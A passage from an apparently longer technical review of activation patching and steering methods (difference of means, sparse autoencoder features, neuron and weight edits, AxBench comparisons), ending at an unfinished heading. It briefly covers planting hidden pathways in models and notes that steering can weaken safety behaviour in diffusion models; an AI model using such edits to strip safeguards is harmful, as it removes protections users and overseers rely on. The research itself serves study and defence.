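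The method was less reliable for concepts other than countries. The full experiment covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four kinds of question for each and 192 trials in all. A swap succeeded if the swapped-in concept's answer became the model's top prediction, which happened in 76 trials. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, month and animal swaps in 34 of 96, and number-word swaps in none of 48. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the original answer, although the new answer often ranked higher than it had before the swap.

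Doubling the strength raised the total to 101 successes. In the three-number example, a doubled edit would change the amounts from (3, 1) to (−1, 5), which goes well beyond swapping them. The extra successes show that a stronger edit can redirect the model, but they are weaker evidence of how it normally computes the answer.

Swaps failed most often when the source concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present before the edit. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small integers elsewhere or represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors. This kind of mismatch also affects names that span several tokens. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the vectors for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change its answer. Swapping vectors for the whole names, which the researchers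 derived from passages leading up to each name, changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". So a failed swap is poor evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

### Choosing the contrast prompt

Activation patching can only locate processing that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre shows where it represents the landmark and retrieves its location. A researcher could look for where the model determines which fact to retrieve by comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

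The choice of prompts can also hide a component that the answer depends on. Suppose one prompt is about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other is about which country Joe Biden leads. In both runs, the model has to recognise a political leader and answer with a country. The components that do this behave alike in the two runs, so patching them has little effect.

The remedy is to try several contrasts and limit each conclusion to the property that changed. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts, which help show what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Researchers can then corrupt all components outside the circuit at once and check whether the model behaves as before.

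### Activations the model would never produce

Combining parts of the activations from two prompts can create an activation that no prompt would produce, even when the prompts are well chosen. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations for some class all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They also found similar departures from natural activations in three common methods, including edits that add the average difference between two groups of activations.

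Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v changes nothing when Wv = 0. But an unnatural activation can also trigger a hidden pathway, a computation that ordinary text never sets off, and the patch may then produce the expected answer through that pathway.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into four models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts and became active only when an edit pushed later activations outside their usual range. The researchers switched the pathways off to identify exactly which successful edits had depended on them. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

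Rejecting edited activations that lie far from natural ones worked badly as a safeguard against misleading successes, in which an edit succeeds through a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures identified these edits with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations than other successful edits did.

Liu and Chen instead check the activity of neurons after the edit. They record each neuron's range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then repeat the edited run with every neuron held within its range. If support for the answer drops a lot, the edit probably relied on unusual activity. Suppose an edit makes the model favour the expected answer by 3 logits, but only by 1 when the neurons are held in range. If the typical margin is 4 logits, the edit scores (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.

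This check identified misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also tests for unusual combinations did better in most of these cases, but it was no better than chance on the pronoun task with Qwen2.5-7B.

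In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on out-of-range neurons. The risk seems higher for methods that search for an effective edit, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until swapping along it gives the desired answer. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models with detectable planted pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes came mainly through those pathways. When they prevented DAS from using the direction it had originally found, about 30 per cent of its successes on a grammar task in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B depended on out-of-range activity. Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty for unnatural activations to DAS training, which made the activations in a 7-billion-parameter model more natural without lowering accuracy.

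J-lens swaps may have the same problem. After a swap replaces "spider" with "ant", most of the activation still comes from a sentence about an animal that spins webs, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. The arithmetic results are somewhat reassuring, because edits based on average activations took effect at the same depths as the J-lens readouts. But those edits can also produce unnatural activations, so checking later neurons would still be useful.

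### Compensation by other components

When researchers disable part of a model, other parts can take over some of its work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in models recalling facts, where disabling one attention layer led another to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70 per cent. At that rate, if a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference, disabling the head would lead other parts to add about 1.4. The measured drop would be only about 0.6, making the head look much less important than it is.

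*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect on a million tokens of text with Pythia-1B, a small open model. The model partly compensated for the loss of many attention heads in the later layers. This happened even for heads in the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the output step remain, so some of the apparent compensation does not come from a later layer taking over the task.

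Researchers can check for compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the logits with the drop after its removal. A large gap suggests that other components made up for the loss. Researchers can also disable the suspected backups together with the head, or test whether the head is sufficient by restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run. If either the head or its backup is enough to produce the answer, restoring the head will reveal its role even though removing it from a clean run barely changes the output.

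## Adding and removing directions in the activations

Activation patching needs a second run for every edit, because the replacement values come from another prompt. Steering reuses one vector. Researchers compute it once, then add it to the activations while the model answers whatever prompt they choose:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The remaining layers continue from h′. Researchers use patching mostly to test how a model reaches a particular answer, and steering mostly to change its behaviour broadly, such as by making its tone warmer or its reasoning shorter.

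### Where steering vectors come from

Turner and colleagues introduced the simplest method, activation addition, in 2023. It needs only two prompts: the model processes both, and the difference between their activations becomes the steering vector. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) gives "love" and "hate" as an example pair. Turner and colleagues used such vectors to shift the sentiment, topic and toxicity of generated text without retraining the model.

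Subtraction cancels what the two activations share and keeps everything else. "Love" and "hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the phrases that usually contain them, and a single pair can't separate these differences. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore uses many pairs of prompts with contrasting answers and takes the difference of means:

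v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

The first mean is taken over activations from examples that show the behaviour, and the second over activations from examples that show its opposite. Suppose an activation has two numbers and only the second relates to politeness. Three polite answers give (2, 6), (4, 5) and (3, 4), and three rude ones give (5, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). The means are (3, 5) and (3, 1), so their difference is v = (0, 4). Using only the first pair would give (−3, 5), and adding that vector would also lower the first number, which is unrelated to politeness.

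Averaging removes accidental differences between the groups but not systematic ones. For mathematical reasoning, Lu and colleagues put correct solutions that ran over the token budget in the less successful group, so their vector could encode brevity as well as correctness. A vector they made by comparing only shorter and longer correct solutions also produced a better student model, which suggests that brevity was part of what helped.

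A third approach trains the vector by gradient descent. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only v until the steered model gives high probability to examples of the desired behaviour. Subramani and colleagues did this in 2022, a year before activation addition. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. He argues that trained vectors steer better than differences of means and damage text quality less, citing two earlier studies and his own comparison.

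A trained vector might work for reasons unrelated to how the model normally represents the behaviour, as happened with distributed alignment search in Liu and Chen's experiments. Hewitt replies that a difference of means is not obviously more natural, since an average of many activations is also an odd object. Trained vectors' better results are a good reason to use them if the only goal is to control the output. A difference of means is more practical in that it requires only running the model on contrasting examples, without any training.

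### Layer, positions and strength

Researchers must also choose where to add the vector and how large to make it. Later layers may cancel an edit made too early, while an edit made too late leaves few layers to act on it, so researchers usually try several layers and keep the one that works best.

Lu and colleagues made a separate vector for each candidate layer, using 2,048 attempts at 512 problems. They then steered the model as it continued unfinished attempts at other problems, and chose the layer and strength that produced the most correct answers. Steering more than doubled the share of correct continuations, but they measured this on the same problems they used to choose the layer and strength, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. Still, choosing among settings is unlikely to explain most of so large a gain.

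The token positions where a vector is added determine which part of the text it affects. Rimsky and colleagues added theirs at positions after the prompt. Lu and colleagues added theirs at the prompt's last token and every token after it. They included the prompt's last token because the model uses its activation to predict the first token of the response. Both choices barely change how the model processes the question.

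A fixed α can push harder at some layers than at others because the length of the residual stream h varies. Lu and colleagues avoid this by scaling v to length 1 and multiplying it by α‖h‖, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they wrote edited descriptions back into a model. For h = (3, 4), which has length 5, an α of 0.2 adds a vector of length 1. A larger α doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. For example, Hewitt trained one vector that steers four different tasks, each at a different strength.

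### Adding, ablating and clamping

Adding a vector changes the activation by the same amount regardless of how much of that vector the activation already contains. Ablation instead removes whatever component the activation has along a direction, and clamping sets that component to a fixed value. If u is a vector of length 1, the component of an activation h along u is the dot product h · u. The table applies all three edits to h = (3, 1) and h = (3, 6), with u = (0, 1).

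| Edit | Formula | Result for (3, 1) | Result for (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | h + 4u | (3, 5) | (3, 10) |
| Ablate | h − (h · u)u | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Clamp to 4 | h + (4 − h · u)u | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

Adding a vector is the natural way to shift a style or tendency. It keeps the differences between tokens, so a passage that was more formal than the rest stays more formal. It can overshoot where the activation's component along the vector was already large. If researchers add the vector at several layers, the shifts accumulate.

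Ablating a direction tests whether the model needs it, because ablation removes whatever the direction contributed. But if the component along that direction is usually around 3, setting it to 0 moves the activation away from its usual value, and setting the component to its average may be a fairer test. Later layers can also write the component back into the stream, so researchers who want to keep it out have to repeat the ablation at each of those layers.

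Clamping lets researchers hold a concept at the same level throughout a text, or compare prompts at the same level. But the direction then no longer carries information about the text, because its value is the same at every token. A clamp can also lower the component, as it does for (3, 6), so it is a poor way to make sure a behaviour only increases.

### Features with names

A difference of means requires examples of the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made list of directions instead. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

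h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vectors dᵢ and the constant b stay fixed after training. An encoder computes the amounts fᵢ for each activation, and most of them are zero. Each dᵢ is one feature, which researchers name after the texts that activate it. To set feature i to a value c, they add the missing amount:

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

For instance, raising a feature from 0.5 to 8 adds 7.5dᵢ to h. This preserves the part of the activation that the sum fails to capture, which would be lost if h were replaced with the edited sum. The edit clamps the encoder's amount fᵢ, which can differ from the component h · dᵢ because the dictionary's directions overlap.

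The best-known demonstration dates from 2024, when Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude Sonnet. According to the LessWrong post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, Anthropic found features for millions of concepts, and these features responded to a concept across languages and media. The blog post *Changing How an AI Thinks, From the Inside* recounts that when Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge, so the edit changed more than the topics Claude brought up.

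A feature's name comes from the texts that activate it, but its effect as a steering vector depends on how later layers process it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report, as an early result, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Neuronpedia lets users steer chat and reasoning models with sparse autoencoder features or their own vectors.

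### Single neurons

A model's feed-forward neurons also provide a built-in dictionary of directions, because each neuron i adds a fixed vector vᵢ to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Raising that activation by 5 adds 5vᵢ, the same as steering with vᵢ at strength 5. Geva and colleagues used this dictionary in LM-Debugger, but much of the later work used sparse autoencoders instead because a single neuron often activates on several unrelated inputs.

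*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, argues that this objection wrongly focuses on what activates neurons rather than what they add to the stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel by promoting the token "John". The two prompts have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

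In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This suggests that a neuron's vector can also steer the model at layers other than its own.

The "John" neuron promotes the name when its activation is negative, so it adds −v to the stream. To promote "John", a researcher would have to lower the neuron's activation. Switching off a single neuron may have little effect, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

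*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. The chosen neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, without any training or labelled examples of their own. As detectors of harmful text, they generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

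Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the model adds the vector only when the context activates the neuron. A researcher who steers with the vector adds it regardless of context.

An extreme version of this experiment covers a whole model. For Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B "Who are you?" while pushing each of its 442,368 neurons alone, first up and then down:

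h′ = h ± α · r · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here r is the typical length of the residual stream after that layer. The strength α started at 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried again at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the coherent reply with the highest α. Of the 884,736 final replies, 34,220 (3.9 per cent) identified Qwen as someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing neuron 271 in layer 7 up produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus."

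At a strength of 1.25, the added vector is longer than a typical activation, and if the two are at right angles, it accounts for 61 per cent of the squared length of the result. Because the pushes are this large, the replies are better evidence about the directions than about what the neurons do at ordinary levels. Pushes with random vectors of the same length would help to separate the effect of each direction from that of a large disturbance. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the researchers only grouped the prompts differently for processing, although 536 of 580 clear personas persisted through three such regroupings. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned the labels, and no person has checked them.

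### Weight edits that act as steering

Steering normally leaves a model's weights alone, but some changes to the weights have the same effect. Suppose the last step of a layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix W and adds the result, y = Wx, to the stream. Now replace W with (I + vuᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix:

W′x = Wx + v(uᵀWx) = y + (u · y)v

The layer's usual output y now becomes y + (u · y)v, so the amount of v added depends linearly on y. With u = (0, 1) and v = (0, 4), the output (3, 1) becomes (3, 5), while (3, 2) becomes (3, 10). Ordinary steering would add (0, 4) in both cases.

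Setting v = −u turns the edit into an ablation, since the output becomes y − (u · y)u. Adding the same vector at every token requires a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output, because the edit adds nothing when u · y is zero. A clamp uses the ablation to remove the old component and the bias to supply the new one. All of these changes affect only what this one matrix writes, so anything other layers have written along u stays in the stream.

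Some changes to the weights cannot be reduced to one vector. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes a method that fine-tunes a model once to produce a behaviour and once to produce its opposite, then uses the difference between the two sets of weight changes as a direction in weight space. This resembles a difference of means, but the direction can alter many matrices at once, including those that control attention. The researchers used it to change traits such as sycophancy, and report that the effects often generalised further than those of activation steering.

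### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

A widely discussed experiment from November 2026 depended on the difference between editing weights and steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model, better at mathematics without gradient training. Qwen often repeats itself while reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra edited 0.016 per cent of Qwen's weights. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and its score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval tripled.

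Takehi and colleagues present the result as an example of weight-space programming, in which a language model works out what each part of a network computes and changes the weights accordingly. They expect language models to reason about the weights and take over work that training algorithms such as Adam now do.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, interpret the same edit as activation steering. By their account, Astra first confirmed from Qwen's answers that looping was a serious problem. It then generated pairs of short texts with and without repetition, used them to build a direction that isolates looping, and applied it to feed-forward output matrices at selected layers. All the steps before the last are the usual way to make a steering vector.

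Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, recovered the formula from the published weights. Astra had changed 64 columns of the feed-forward output matrix in each of layers 15 and 19. Each column is one neuron's output vector and contains 1,024 numbers, which makes 131,072 weights in all. On those columns, the change is almost exactly

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Astra's edit is the general form with v = −6u. If the 64 neurons would have added (3, 1) and u is (0, 1), they now add (3, −5). The edit reverses the component along u and makes it five times as large, whereas an ablation would remove it and leave (3, 0).

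The edit changed the activations more when the reasoning had fallen into a loop, where it was needed, because the 64 neurons wrote 40 to 56 per cent more along u there than in reasoning that reached an end. In looping text, the edit also reduced the cosine similarity between the whole residual stream and u, from about 0.21 to 0.07 in layer 15 and from about 0.25 to 0.10 in layer 19.

In Astra's formula, the same u both measures the component and sets the direction of the push. Wang, Hsu and colleagues kept that direction but trained a separate "sensing vector" to set the strength of the push, which improved the edit further. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers did. This may be because the synthetic pairs differ in little except repetition, while real answers also differ in topic, length and difficulty.

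Astra did change weights, and the change does act as steering, so the two accounts can both be right about the mechanism. They differ on what the result shows about Astra's abilities. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. The same attempt on a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters failed. Honnibal considers the Qwen result work that a human engineer could do. These facts favour the steering account of the Qwen edit, but they don't weaken the results on small networks.

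In practice, an edit stored in the weights works in any program that can run the model, without extra code to change the activations at each token. But it is harder to switch off partway through an answer than an edit made to the activations.

### A constant push through the weights

Syed also tested how much the choice of weights matters. He had Qwen answer practice problems, kept its correct answers, and trained only the weights with the largest gradients on those answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 1,398 of these weights raised the score on MATH-500 from 15.4 to 42.9 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for training 1,398 weights at random positions. With 139,750 weights, roughly as many as Astra edited, random positions did as well as chosen ones, so the small share of weights in Astra's edit doesn't by itself show that Astra chose them well.

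Most of the 1,398 weights were in four columns that pass on nearly constant signals in the first three layers. One of these signals averaged −2.69, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. Qwen's linear layers have no biases, but a weight multiplied by an almost constant signal can act as one. If the signal's mean is μ and training changes its column by Δ, the layer adds roughly the same vector at every token:

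b = μΔ

Where a layer has several such columns, their contributions add up. Syed checked this by training the four columns alone, calculating the resulting vector for each of the three layers and adding these vectors to the original model. On 96 problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8 per cent, the model with trained columns 42.7 and the original 11.5. The first two scores are too close to tell apart with so few problems. But the model with the added vectors ended its reasoning in only 57 answers, compared with 69 for the model with trained columns, so the vectors did not reproduce the whole effect.

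In looping text, the constant push slightly lowered the average log probability of the marker that closes the reasoning, but raised its highest value in each text. A fixed bias on the marker's logit would make the marker more likely at every token. In the edited model's finished answers, the original model would usually have closed the reasoning at the same point. The original model could stop once a solution was finished but rarely reached one, and the edit changed the steps that led there.

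A fair comparison of the two edits depends on how long the model may write. The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems that each version finished and answered correctly within 32,768 tokens, under Takehi and colleagues' settings.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Correct (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1 | 21,966 |
| Syed's edit of 1,398 weights | 45.7 | 6,861 |
| Astra's edit and Syed's edit of 139,750 weights | 49.7 | 4,382 |
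| The same, with Syed's edit at half strength | 62.2 | 11,523 |

At 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent for Syed's smaller one. Astra's edit was right in 76.8 per cent of the answers it finished but left about a third unfinished. Syed's edit finished 87.6 per cent and was right in about half of those. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and that a weaker constant push makes the model stop once it is done. The combined score is slightly inflated because he picked the best of three strengths on the same problems. But quarter strength also reached 59.8 per cent, so the gain doesn't depend on a single setting.

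Much of the improvement comes from restoring an ability Qwen already had. With reasoning mode off, the unedited model solved 41.0 per cent of the problems. Syed's edits did not raise that score or help with programming tasks.

### Steering diffusion language models

The models discussed so far write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with a response made of blanks and fills them in over a series of denoising steps. At each step, it processes the prompt and the partly filled response together, and every position can attend to every other. An edit at one position can therefore affect text on both sides, whereas in a left-to-right model it affects only later tokens.

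Shnaidman and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors for three diffusion language models, including LLaDA-8B-Instruct, using only one forward pass over each prompt and no denoising. They then applied a single direction throughout generation. Their case study examined safety behaviour, which steering can weaken in diffusion models as well as in autoregressive ones.

The edit had the most influence in the early denoising steps and in the middle to late layers. The early steps may matter most because the first words a model fills in limit which words can plausibly go around them.

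Even the formatting tokens before the user's request gave effective vectors. Useful directions would be hard to find there in an ordinary model, but in a diffusion model these tokens can attend to the request that comes after them.

The directions transferred well between English and Chinese within a model trained on both. A direction from LLaDA did not work reliably in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary left-to-right model. The method for making vectors therefore carries over to diffusion models, but researchers have to take the vector from the model they want to steer, or at least from a closely related one.

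## How reliably activation edits control behaviour

An edit can produce the intended behaviour and still ruin the answer. If a researcher steers a model towards mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge and asks for a pasta recipe, the model might leave out the bridge, write about the bridge instead of giving the recipe, or combine the two in garbled sentences. Researchers testing control therefore have to check whether the target behaviour appears, whether the answer still follows the instruction and whether the text stays fluent.

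### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that scores all three. It covers 500 concepts, which they took from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the steered model answers ten general instructions. Another language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept (C), the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

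score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

A fluent essay that discusses the bridge but gives no recipe might get C = 2, I = 0 and F = 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. If the essay mentioned pasta and got I = 1, the harmonic mean would be 1.5. Making an edit strong enough to put the concept in every answer therefore doesn't improve the score if the answers stop making sense.

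Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept. They picked the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five, so that the choice of strength would not inflate the result. The table shows averages over two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
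| LoReFT, a trained edit to a few dimensions of the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect the concept and steer towards it | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.026 |

Prompting had the highest average score. It also gained most from a larger model, with its score rising from about 0.7 on the 2B model to about 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1 did no better on the larger one. Hewitt's claim that trained vectors steer better than differences of means holds here for ReFT-r1 but not for the vector trained only to steer, so how well a trained vector steers depends heavily on how it is trained.

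Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because their features were poorly labelled. The benchmark used each feature's automatic description without checking it, and these descriptions often name a particular word instead of a broader idea. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with supervision, which greatly improved the score and brought it close to LoRA's, though LoRA scored well below prompting.

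### Flow-based steering

Ordinary steering moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, suspected that this was too rigid, and trained a network to choose the movement. Their method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), takes an activation h, a time t and a written description c of the concept. It returns a velocity v(h, t, c), which gives the direction and speed at which to move the activation. FLAS then moves the activation in N steps:

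hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Here h₀ is the original activation, and h_N is the one the next layer receives. The total time T acts as the steering strength. Suppose T = 2 and N = 2, so each step lasts one unit of time. If h₀ is (3, 1) and the velocity there is (0, 2), the first step moves the activation to (3, 3). If the velocity at (3, 3) is (1, 1), the second step moves it to (4, 4), so the path bends. If the velocity v were constant, FLAS would add T · v to every activation, which is ordinary steering.

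Jin and colleagues trained the network on texts expressing about 16,000 concepts, without changing Gemma's weights. Because the network works from a description, it can also steer towards concepts it was not trained on. On these held-out concepts, with T = 2 and three steps, FLAS scored 1.015 on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the 9B version, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091.

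The lead on the smaller model is clear. Its score fell to 0.837 with a single step, so the ability to change direction accounts for much of the gain. The lead of 0.022 on the larger model is too small to be conclusive, because the uncertainty is probably similar to that on the smaller model, whose score from 100 concepts has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.968 to 1.060. Jin and colleagues also took the prompting scores from earlier work and had to choose their own held-out concepts because the original list was not public, so the two methods were probably tested on different concepts.

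### Later comparisons with prompting

A later method has a bigger lead over prompting on AxBench. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports higher scores than prompting on all six models tested, including 1.52 against 1.24 on Gemma-2-9B. However, the method adds trained adapters to the attention weights instead of editing activations directly. The same adapters serve every concept, so the concept has to come from the model's input. The method therefore seems closer to training a model to follow steering prompts than to replacing the prompt.

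Broader tests are less favourable to activation edits. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including FLAS and prompting, on the two Gemma models. Besides fluency and relevance, it measured general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, and averaged the losses into one measure of side effects. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

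They also applied steering methods trained on English examples to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. The first three columns give changes on scales from 0 to 2, and the last gives the share of the improvement in overall score that remained in the other languages. A-PSR is a trained method that adjusts its strength at each token.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Improvement retained |
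|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 43% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% |

FLAS put slightly more of the concept into English answers than prompting did, but its answers strayed much further from the question. This comparison may understate what FLAS can do, because Yang and colleagues used data for 500 concepts. In Jin and colleagues' tests, FLAS overtook prompting on held-out concepts only when it was trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

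Whether editing works better than prompting also depends on the behaviour. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from a difference of means and remove the directions along which other concepts vary more than the target does. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.03 on AxBench and their edit scored 0.84. But on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, their edit scored 92.2, compared with 71.9 for prompting and 79.5 for the unedited model. It also led by about 12 points on personality traits and on emotions. The prompts were short instructions, while the researchers tuned the edit for each concept, so better prompts might narrow these gaps. In *RealControlBench* (2026), a test that includes reasoning and tool use, prompting followed instructions better than every steering method on three models.

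### Examples pushed the wrong way

All these scores are averages, and an edit that works on average can still have the opposite effect on a particular question. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They made difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat with multiple-choice questions. For each question, they checked whether steering raised the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour relative to that of the other answer.

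Steering raised the relative likelihood of the answer showing the target behaviour on average, but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would lower the relative likelihood about half the time, so where the share was near 50 per cent, steering gave no dependable control over individual answers. Vectors made from seven ways of writing the training prompts performed about equally well, though they often pointed in quite different directions.

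Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. One is directional agreement. Each training question gives one difference between the activation for the matching answer and the activation for the other answer, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Agreement is the cosine between each difference dᵢ and the vector:

cos(dᵢ, v) = (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

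If two questions give the differences (12, 5) and (12, −5), their average is (12, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with it. If the differences are instead (5, 12) and (5, −12), the average is (5, 0) and the cosine similarities are only 0.38, so the average describes neither question well.

The other property is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. The discriminability index d′ is the distance between the group means divided by their typical spread:

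d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

If the group means are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives d′ = 4, and the groups barely overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1, and they overlap heavily. Higher values of both measures were associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way. Developers can calculate both measures before steering the model, so low values can serve as an early warning that steering may be unreliable.

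The longer *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction cannot represent well. The measurements fit this explanation, but noisy or badly matched training examples could also scatter the differences. Both works cover only one model and one steering method, so the one-third figure may not apply elsewhere.

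### Transfer to other models

Methods that work on one model often fail on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a few models.

DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. It applies the logit lens to an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen most by the final layer. On the original Llama 7B, it raised the share of probability on true answers in TruthfulQA from 0.41 to 0.52. Among the nine other models, only Pythia 6.9B improved by a similar amount, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46. DoLa relies on true answers gaining probability gradually through the layers, but in several of the models, true and false answers rose at the same late layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

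Another method, the task vector, copies an activation from a prompt with worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, into a prompt without any, trying to make the model perform the task as if it had seen the examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer and kept the best, but the edited model reached 90 per cent of the accuracy it had when given five examples in only 35 per cent of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors, which come from selected attention heads, reached that level in 52 per cent of combinations after a search for the best settings.

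The researchers compared the models' sizes, attention types and other design features but found no clear pattern that explained the differences. Anyone applying a published method to a new model therefore has to test it on that model.

### When the test measures something else

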